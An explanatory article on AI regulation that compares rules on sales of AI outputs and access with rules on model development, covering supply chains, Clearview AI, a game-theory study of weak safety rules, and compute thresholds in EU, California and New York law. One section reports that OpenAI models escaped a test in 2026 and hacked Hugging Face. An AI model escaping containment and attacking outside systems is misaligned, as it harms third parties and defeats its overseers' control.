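# Regulating the Sale of AI Outputs or the Development of AI Models

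## What is bought and sold when AI is made and used

AI regulation consists of laws that try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does. Much of it is new. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI. Some AI laws restrict how companies build AI systems, while others restrict what companies may sell or what buyers may do with the product.

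Laws limited the sale of information before the current wave of AI. US export controls cover software and technical information as well as goods. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue over the handling of their face, voice and fingerprint data, and several states regulate data brokers, companies that sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Similar rules might be able to limit the harms of advanced AI, or the law might have to govern how the models themselves are built. Which approach is needed depends partly on what is bought and sold at each step, from making a chip to acting on an AI system's answer.

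### From chips to an answer

The supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company that is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines leading factories use to print the finest circuits. ASML sells them to manufacturers such as TSMC of Taiwan, which makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips. TSMC makes chips for companies that design them, above all Nvidia, whose share of AI chip design Curl and Rozenshtein put at 80 to 95 per cent. These three steps are the narrowest chokepoints in the chain, meaning necessary steps that few parties control.

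Nvidia sells its processors to cloud companies and to firms that build AI themselves. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia processors in 2026, provided that Nvidia could get permission to sell its H200 processors in China. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) includes this plan in a database of supply links, which a language model extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. The researchers checked fifty links by hand. They confirmed forty-five in full, found one with the wrong status, and could not check four because the sources were no longer accessible. The database does not include private deals, so it is better evidence that a link exists than that one does not.

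A developer needs computing power and data to train a model. Most developers rent the computing power from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Some of the data comes free from the public web, and some comes from suppliers such as Scale AI, which has prepared or labelled training data for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

Training turns these purchases into a model. The developer begins with a program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, called the model weights. For a language model, the program predicts the next word of a text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in the prediction. It repeats this over a large part of the internet. A later stage, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour with narrower data and feedback. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the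 finished weights as essentially the model's knowledge. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. At this point the developer has not yet sold anything.

A developer that has trained a model can use it only inside the company, which is called internal deployment. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model open-weight, or sell access, as developers usually do with the most powerful models on the market. When a developer sells access, the weights stay on servers that it or a cloud partner controls. The customer sends a request over the internet, and the model returns an output such as text, code, an image or a score. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, but it has no such control over copies of weights that it has published.

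Access to a model often passes through several companies. According to the database of Cen and colleagues, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance reaches OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The company that made a model therefore does not always know who the buyer is.

Many buyers also change the model before they resell it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) focuses on an arrangement in which the developer supplies a base model and the computers, and the buyer supplies specialist data and expertise. Together they fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the buyer's data, and the buyer sells the result to end users. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company makes the base model, and another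 fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals. The paper compares the result to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, because nobody can easily work out from the finished model alone which supplier contributed what. This makes it hard to apply any rule that depends on tracing an output back to what went into it.

In the AI supply chain, chips, training data, training and the finished model are upstream, while access, output and use are downstream. Google operates in both parts, renting out computing, supplying data through YouTube, developing models and selling applications. Outputs can also become training data, as when a customer posts articles generated with a language model online and the developer's software collects them to train the next version.

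### A company that sells face matches

A smaller business goes through the same steps with fewer parties. Clearview AI, a US company, sells face search to police forces. An officer uploads a photograph of a stranger and gets back pictures of the same person from around the web. *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial counterparts, describes how the service works.

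The company first uses an automated crawler to copy images containing faces from public web pages, along with each page's title, link and description. It pays nobody for the images, and the people in them have no say. Clearview had collected more than three billion images by 2021. The Upper Tribunal put the number in the tens of billions in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a British case about the same service.

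The company then computes a faceprint from each photograph. A neural network, the kind of model that underlies most current AI, converts the face into a vector, which in Clearview's case is a list of 512 numbers. The faceprint is derived data, meaning data computed from other data. So is a profile of a person's health or religion that a broker infers from phone location records. Although the photograph was already public, the faceprint was not, and a computer can use it to find one person among billions of pictures, which nobody could do by looking.

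The network can do this only because the company, or a supplier, has trained it on photographs of people whose identity is already known. Training adjusts the weights until two pictures of the same person yield similar vectors and pictures of different people yield different ones. The weights are a separate asset from the database of faceprints. A thief who took only the weights could compute new faceprints but would have no collection to search. The stored faceprints cannot be matched to a new photograph without the network, and Clearview told the commissioners that its vectors were useless outside its own app.

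The customer buys access to the system. When the officer uploads a picture, the network computes its vector, and the software compares that vector with every one in the database and returns the closest matches, with titles and links. This list is the output. The officer doesn't receive the weights or the database. The officer then uses the output by following a link, questioning someone, and perhaps making an arrest.

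Organisations can use an AI service without paying for it. The Canadian commissioners learned of 48 Clearview accounts at police forces and other organisations in Canada, whose users had run thousands of searches. Only the national police had become a paying customer; the others could try the service free. A rule covering only sales would have missed nearly all of these accounts, so drafters who want to regulate transfers have to decide whether to cover licences, exports and free access too.

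The harms also occur at different steps. A wrong match can lead police to the wrong person only after the company has delivered an output. But if people are right to object to a private company holding their faceprints at all, the company has wronged them before its first customer signs up.

### Where a rule applies and what triggers it

Any rule on the AI business applies at some step in the supply chain, upstream or downstream, and has a trigger, the event that makes it apply to a particular company or person. People often confuse the step with the trigger. The trigger may be a transfer, such as a sale, licence, export or grant of access, or an activity, such as training or using a model. A transaction rule applies because of a transfer. A development rule applies because someone builds a model, or because of what the model can do, whether or not anyone sells anything.

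Place and trigger vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Trigger: a transfer | Trigger: an activity |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream** | Export licences for advanced AI chips: the seller needs permission before it ships | Compute thresholds: duties begin once a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computation |
| **Downstream** | Limits on selling faceprints, or on selling access to a model | Bans on particular uses, such as city bans on face recognition by police |

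Both cells in the left-hand column contain transaction rules, and the top-right cell contains development rules. The bottom-right cell contains bans on use, which are neither transaction rules nor development rules. A police force that built its own face-search system without buying or selling anything would still break a city's ban on use by running it.

The slogan "regulate the sale, not the development" compares an event that triggers a rule with a stage in the chain of making and using AI. The two can overlap. An export licence for AI chips is a rule on sales, and one of its aims is to slow the development of AI abroad. Someone who follows the slogan would have to support the licence because it regulates sales and oppose it because it restricts development. The slogan also gives no guidance on the police ban.

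Perault (2025) draws a tidier contrast in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in technology startups. He argued that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but does not dictate how companies make hammers, and that lawmakers should treat AI the same way. Use and development are both activities, though, so his contrast falls within the right-hand column of the table. It does not settle what to do about a developer that sells access to a customer it has reason to distrust.

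*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) starts from the same debate between rules on models and rules on uses, but proposes basing regulation on the kind of company. A firm would be regulated once, for example, its yearly spending on AI research passed a set amount. Like a rule on development, this could apply before a sale, but it would not depend on the properties of any single model.

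Statutes and proposals often fall into more than one cell. The European Union's AI Act places duties on makers of general-purpose models, which puts it in the top right cell. But its definition of such a model, which Aspen Digital reproduces in a collection of legal definitions, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a rule about models depends in part on a transfer. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a proposal that would require cloud companies to get government approval before letting a customer carry out a training run above a certain size. The duty would fall on the cloud company, but the size of the customer's training run would trigger it.

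A rule's label can also mislead. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of state AI bills on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, found that about three-quarters of the bills it examined targeted uses. It cautions that this count can mislead, because a fraud statute that also makes model developers liable for their customers' frauds reads like a rule on use but in practice forces developers to change how they build. To place a rule in the table, a drafter has to look at who must do something differently, and when, as well as at the conduct named in the title.

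What triggers a rule matters a good deal in December 2026 because of where the strongest models are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the public access to powerful models, so a transaction rule can apply to the seller, the buyer and the account. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also hold models far more powerful than their public ones. While nobody outside the companies has access to those models, no transfer takes place, and only a rule with some other trigger applies. Open-weight models are close behind the public ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put their lag at less than a year. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three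 months behind in early December. Anyone can download it, so a transaction rule has no account to close, and its developer is in China, where a development rule passed in Washington or Brussels has little force.

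## How to tell whether a sale is a good place to stop a harm

A transaction rule can stop a harm only if the harm depends on a transfer. To check this, a drafter can list the steps that lead to the harm, from getting the first thing the wrongdoer needs to the injury, and mark each step where something changes hands.

Suppose a scammer copies a recording of a young man from social media, feeds it to a voice-cloning model, and gets back audio of him pleading for help. The scammer then phones the young man's mother and collects the money she sends. Nobody sold the recording, so that step has no seller to regulate. The four remaining transfers are access to the model, the audio it returns, the phone service and the payment.

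The drafter then asks five questions about each transfer:

1. Must the harm pass through it? A rule on sales misses a wrongdoer who can make the thing or already has it.
2. Are there few sellers? A regulator can watch five companies far more closely than five thousand.
3. Can an outsider see it? A customs officer can inspect a shipment of chips, but nobody outside a company can easily tell whether its staff follow its safety policy.
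4. Can a refused buyer get the same thing elsewhere? The alternative may be a foreign seller, a free download or a stolen copy.
5. Does stopping it also stop much good use?

A transfer that does well on the first four questions is a chokepoint, and the fifth helps to decide whether closing it is worthwhile. In the example, the scam needs a cloning model, but a scammer refused by one company can download a free model instead. Only the scammer hears the audio before the call, and the call looks like millions of others. The payment is a more promising place to intervene because the scam fails without it, banks already keep records, and a bank can hold an unusual payment for a day with little inconvenience to honest customers. Some scams would still succeed, since scammers could ask for gift cards instead.

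The best place to stop this harm is therefore outside the AI business. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators look at the whole chain of risk behind a use and strengthen the other constraints that limit harm, instead of concentrating on the AI system.

### Choosing the kind of rule

Once a transfer looks like a good place to intervene, the drafter has to decide whether the rule should prevent the harm or respond to it. A licence requirement applies before the sale, while liability applies mostly afterwards. Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention where the harm is fast or hard to reverse, as with an attack on a power grid or a fake video in the last days of an election campaign. But prevention requires the government to predict the harm, which is difficult with a general-purpose technology. Responding lets lawmakers learn from what goes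 wrong, but victims bear the loss first, and those without lawyers or with losses too small to sue over may never recover it.

A rule also needs an agency with the legal authority, expertise and budget to enforce it. Research has found that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, so Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that spending on detection may do more than raising fines. This is why it matters so much whether a transfer is visible. They add that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it burdens honest sellers and gives a false impression of oversight.

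The drafter must then choose who carries the duty. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, often places liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party can be hard to identify. If a patient relies on false medical advice from a chatbot, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company deploying the chatbot could have added warnings, and the patient could have asked a doctor. Curl and Rozenshtein would start by placing liability on developers and deployers for unpredictable failures of the system, and on the user for deliberate misuse.

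When no transfer passes the test, the drafter can consider a ban on the use, a rule on development, or a defence that makes the harm less damaging. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend defences where possible, such as using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

### Scoring chips, weights, access and outputs

Researchers who study how to govern AI through computing power use a similar list. Curl and Rozenshtein, drawing on work by Girish Sastry and colleagues, name four properties that make chips governable. Chips are detectable, because outsiders can spot large collections of them; excludable, because a seller can keep them from a buyer; and quantifiable, because a regulator can measure what they do. The fourth property is that few companies make them.

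These properties concern only whether a government can control something, so the table adds a fifth column for how much good use the control would stop. The scores are rough judgements about the most powerful models and the hardware behind them.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers | Rule can spare good uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | High | High | High | High | Low |
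| Unpublished weights | Low | High | Medium | High | High |
| Published weights | Low | None | Low | Medium | Low |
| Access to a model | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Outputs | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |

Chips are the easiest to control. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of them in data centres that use a lot of power, and some of these sites are visible in satellite images. A chip can perform only a limited number of operations a second, so computing capacity used by one customer is unavailable to another. A regulator can define a limit by operations per second or by the speed at which chips exchange data.

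But an exporter that refuses a shipment of chips cannot tell whether they would have been used for weapons research or climate modelling. Chip controls can also become less effective over time if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing. Buyers cut off from the best chips have a reason to find substitutes, and Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the efficient models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek may be an unintended result of US export controls. Analysts disagree about whether the controls have helped China's chip industry.

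Model weights are a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still deny them to everyone else, and a ban on transferring them would affect most customers little, since they buy access instead. After the weights are published, nobody can recall or count the copies. A rule on transferring weights therefore has to apply before the first release, when it also stops every researcher and small company that would have used the download well.

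Access is easier to control over time. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that cloud companies already measure what each customer uses, because they bill for it, and can cut a customer off at once. A company that sells access to a model can do much the same. But only the seller sees each request, so a regulator depends on the seller's records, and the number of requests is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. Curl and Rozenshtein also worry that monitoring by cloud companies could expose customers' trade secrets, and that officials could use this control to cut off companies they dislike.

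A company that sells access to a model can refuse some customers and serve others only if it knows who they are. Benjamin Laufer, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, describes a case where this was not possible in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East). In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Within weeks Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 with public weights. The order was easy to carry out, but without customer checks it also cut off all the permitted users, and foreign buyers soon had another powerful model available.

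Outputs are the hardest to control. Anyone can copy a paragraph and pass it on. Developers can mark what their models produce, but determined users can remove the marks, and the makers of open-weight models may not add them. Counting the words does not measure the harm, because the same text may be a phishing email or honest marketing. A few outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, and a ban on those can be very precise. A sale of outputs can be a chokepoint if only one company can produce them, as with a search of a private collection of faceprints. The collection is the scarce thing in that case, so a rule on access to it would provide most of the control.

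Controls therefore tend to become weaker but more precise further down the chain. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that controls on chips, cloud computing and data suit harms that regulators can recognise without knowing the context, and that rules nearer the user suit other harms.

### How a rule on one company changes what others do

So far the test applies to each transfer separately. But companies in a supply chain share the work of making a product safe, and a duty on one can change how much the others do.

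Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the research in July 2026. Their game has two companies, a general developer that makes a base model and a specialist that adapts it for one market, such as software for doctors. It runs in this order:

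1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The general developer chooses how safe to make the base model, or walks away.
4. The specialist sees that choice and raises the safety of the product further, leaves it as it is, or walks away.
5. The product earns revenue. If either company has walked away, both get nothing.

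In the simplest version safety is the only thing the companies choose. Call the safety of the base model *a* and that of the finished product *b*. The revenue is *r* times *b*, so buyers pay more for a safer product, and the general developer gets a share *s* of it. The payoffs are:

- General developer: *s* × *r* × *b* − *c* × *a*²
- Specialist: (1 − *s*) × *r* × *b* − *d* × (*b* − *a*)²

The numbers *c* and *d* set how expensive safety is for each company. The cost rises with the square of the improvement, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost.

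Suppose *r*, *c* and *d* all equal 1, and the companies split the revenue evenly whatever the rule. Without regulation, the general developer does best by bringing the base model to 0.25. The specialist does best by adding another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires a safety level of 0.40 from the specialist alone. The product already exceeds this, but the rule makes it less safe because the general developer can now spend nothing on safety and rely on the law. The specialist would add only 0.25 by choice, but it must reach 0.40 to sell the product, and it does so because it still makes a small profit of 0.04. The general developer collects half of 0.40, or 0.20, with no costs. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing, and the safety of the product falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

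| Minimum safety level (illustrative) | Base model | Finished product | General developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.30 for the general developer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.30 for the general developer, 0.60 for the specialist | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

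A stricter rule on the specialist raises safety, but the general developer puts in just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes the rest of the profit. A rule on the general developer alone cannot reduce safety in this example, because the specialist adds 0.25 whatever it receives.

When both companies have duties, the product is safer and both earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have reached this result by a promise, because once the general developer had paid for a safer base model, the specialist would have done better by cutting its own contribution. The law removes that incentive.

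Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some weak rule on the specialist alone will reduce safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. A weak rule requires less safety than the companies would have reached without regulation. A requirement at or above that level cannot reduce safety. In the example, requirements between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety, and this range is wider when the general developer gets a larger share of the revenue. In *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, Yildirim (2026) quoted Laufer calling the general developer's response "free-riding behavior".

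The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the paper's worked example, the companies renegotiate the revenue split after the regulator announces a requirement of 0.49, and safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The paper also reports solutions to 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist backfired in those too. These versions all had the same costs and revenue, and differed only in the safety requirements and the revenue split. None of this is evidence about how real companies have responded to a law.

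One of the two assumptions that matter most when applying the result is that buyers pay for safety. If a product mainly endangers strangers, its buyers may pay nothing extra to protect them. A general developer that cared only about revenue would then already be investing nothing in safety, so a weak rule on the specialist could not make the general developer invest less.

The other assumption is that the specialist can make up for what the general developer leaves out. Laufer himself notes that a company building medical software cannot easily find flaws inherited from the base model. In the formulas, as safety becomes more expensive for the specialist, the general developer must contribute more to keep the specialist in the market, and the range of rules that backfire narrows.

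The result still casts doubt on the search for a single least-cost avoider. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer argues that policymakers should ask what each company needs to contribute to make a product safe, and how a rule on one company would affect the others. He compares a rule on applications alone to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient and places no duties on their suppliers. The test for a sale rule should therefore also cover what the other companies might stop doing. For example, if the law made only the companies that resell a model check their customers, the developer might be less careful about whom it supplies.

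### Companies that modify someone else's model

The specialist in this game can only add safety to the base model, but real companies can also remove it. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and a customer may then train the refusals away. A customer can also make a model more dangerous without intending harm, through a legitimate improvement to its abilities.

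*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compares three approaches governments could take to this. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another organisation's model, whether by further training or by building software around it. Companies that use a model unchanged are outside its scope.

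A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test the models they modify for new dangerous abilities and to report incidents. But these developers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world, and are growing in number. Compliance would be hardest for the smallest, and many would lack the information about the original model that they need to test their version properly. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any such duties to developers likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

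Alternatively, the government could make the original developer responsible for limiting what others can do to its model. There are few such companies, and they have more resources. But they cannot foresee every modification, and they might protect themselves by forbidding harmless ones. A regulator that had power only over the original developer might also be unable to step in when the developer's safeguards failed.

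The lightest approach is to write no new regulation, publish voluntary guidance, and clarify how tort law applies to people who modify models. This keeps the law narrow and costs businesses the least, but it may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, and they say any regulation of the original developers should require them to address modifications. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order avoids putting a weak rule on the specialist alone, which backfires in the game. They assume, however, that governments will regulate the original developers anyway, and their main examples are the European Union and Britain. Under the EU's AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, so the law could apply to the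 company that modified it, but the EU's AI Office has indicated that it expects this to affect very few companies.

Whether a sale rule can help depends on where the customer modifies the model. If they fine-tune it on the developer's servers, the developer can inspect the training data and test the result before letting the customer use it, and a rule on the sale of access can require these checks. If the customer has downloaded the weights, they can modify the model on their own hardware, and there is no further transfer to regulate.

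## What rules on development reach and what they miss

A rule on sales cannot reach a model that a customer has already downloaded or one that a developer keeps for itself, so some governments also regulate the companies that build models.

Rules on AI development usually apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. A developer has to reserve computing in advance, so it can know before training starts whether the law will cover the model. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models. A developer covered by the rule may have to test the model for dangerous abilities, write a safety plan, report incidents and protect the model's weights from theft. The penalty for breaking the rule is usually a fine.

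### The laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has similar abilities. It has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

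California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained or started training a model above that threshold, but its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which an analysis by the California Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The act does not set a level of safety that models must meet. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less.

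SB 53 covers even models that nobody sells. The bill's text, as the law firm Sidley reproduces it, requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and lawmakers aligned its thresholds with California's. Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this emphasis on disclosure as the right way to start, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

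| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | Any | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Above $500 million in revenue |
| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

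The fines differ greatly in size. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company spends the equivalent of California's maximum fine for one violation about every 15 minutes. Under the European rule, a company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion.

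The AI Act also has a downstream half, which covers AI systems built for particular uses. It applies to companies outside the EU if people inside the EU use the system's output. If a firm in India runs software that ranks job applicants and emails the ranking to an employer in Germany, the Act's rules on recruitment systems apply to the firm, even if it has sold no software in Europe and the model has never run there. The drafters wanted to stop European companies from avoiding the law by sending the work abroad. But a regulator would find it much easier to act against the German employer, which has its own duties as a user of the system.

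### What SB 53 missed in its first year

In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This is probably because the statute counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and hacking a website does not normally injure anyone.

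An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a broader definition and would have required reports of a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this clearly raised the risk of a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the narrowing was a mistake.

The hack changed some positions. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wanted California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety plans that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

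The agencies' recommendations followed in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan in which the state would write baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. These are only recommendations, but they show how far a development rule can go beyond disclosure. A sale rule has no equivalent of the cap on recursive self-improvement, because a company that uses its own model to help build the next one isn't selling it.

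GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules, a purpose the law can still serve after missing a single incident. Companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. But the state receives evidence only about events that fit its definitions, which were written by people who had not yet seen a model break into another company.

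### Proposals in Congress and a voluntary accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of these state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

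The proposals differ in how much they require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval, much like a licence, before releasing an advanced model. A company that kept the model for its own staff would not need approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

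Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments carry out a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. The accord needs no threshold because it applies only to companies that sign it, but this also means a developer can avoid it by not signing. It has no statutory penalty.

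### What a threshold of 10²⁶ now covers

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He added that public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high. Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes post-training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026). SB 53 also counts post-training, so the figure can be compared directly with the law's threshold.

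This does not free Anthropic from SB 53. A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and a reply in the same forum discussion noted that Anthropic's strongest models may well be above it. But the law's main duties apply only to frontier models. Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report on a model below the threshold or report an incident that such a model causes. A rival whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable those models were.

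Most of these models probably still fall under the European rule, because its threshold is a tenth of California's. However, Kaplan's statement does not include figures for individual models, and many of them were trained with considerably less than 10²⁶ operations.

A fixed compute threshold weakens mainly because algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the computation. The table applies that rate to an imaginary model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today.

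| When a developer trains it | Operations needed for the same ability | Above California's threshold? | Above the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| In one year | 5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| In two years | 8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The model would drop below California's limit after about seven months. The first company to reach a dangerous ability might therefore have to test for it and publish a safety plan, while one that reached it a year later would not. Leading developers may use the savings for larger training runs and stay above the limit, but Kaplan's disclosure shows that they do not always need larger runs.

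The threshold also misses computation used after training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more computing time for each answer. Its training total stays the same whether the user pays for ten seconds of computing or ten hours. A company can also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each below the threshold, and get results that none of them could achieve alone.

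Even the training total is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from a saved copy. If a large model discovers a better design and the company uses it to train a small one, lawmakers must decide whether the small model counts. Each state could answer these questions differently. Companies would have reason to stay just below the limit, and regulators would have to audit training records to catch them.

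Ball and Ramakrishnan also predicted in 2025 that the most powerful models of the next few years would probably exceed any computing threshold set at the time, and that cheaper computing would eventually push models of little concern over it too. Kaplan's figures show that the first prediction was wrong for a good share of Anthropic's models, but they strengthen the broader case against relying on computation.

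Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies voluntarily adopt limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. Each company would promise not to cross a certain level until it was better able to understand and monitor its models. But reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards successful answers, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 to 149. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring safety problems of its own.

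Kaplan proposes combining tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successor. A law could use these as triggers, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would subject them to the law. Kaplan's proposal partly addresses this by giving independent evaluators access to the companies' internal work, but it requires far more trust and staff than checking a developer's computing bill.

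A rule could also count the total computation a company uses to improve its models, instead of counting it model by model. This would cover a company that trained many models, each below 10²⁶ operations. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which activities should count. Their definition leaves out some safety work and product development, and when there is doubt it counts an activity as improving capabilities. But companies would try to relabel their research as safety work, and Westover and Sheffield accept that the simplest protection would be to count everything.

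### Whether to regulate uses, models or companies

If thresholds are this unreliable, lawmakers could leave development alone and punish harmful uses, which is Perault's position. He notes that Congress helped the internet grow in the 1990s without regulating the protocols that connect computers, and courts dealt with people who broke the law online. Laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already apply to people who use AI. Prosecutors may lack technical training, but funding can provide it. Rules on development would add legal costs that large companies can afford and startups cannot.

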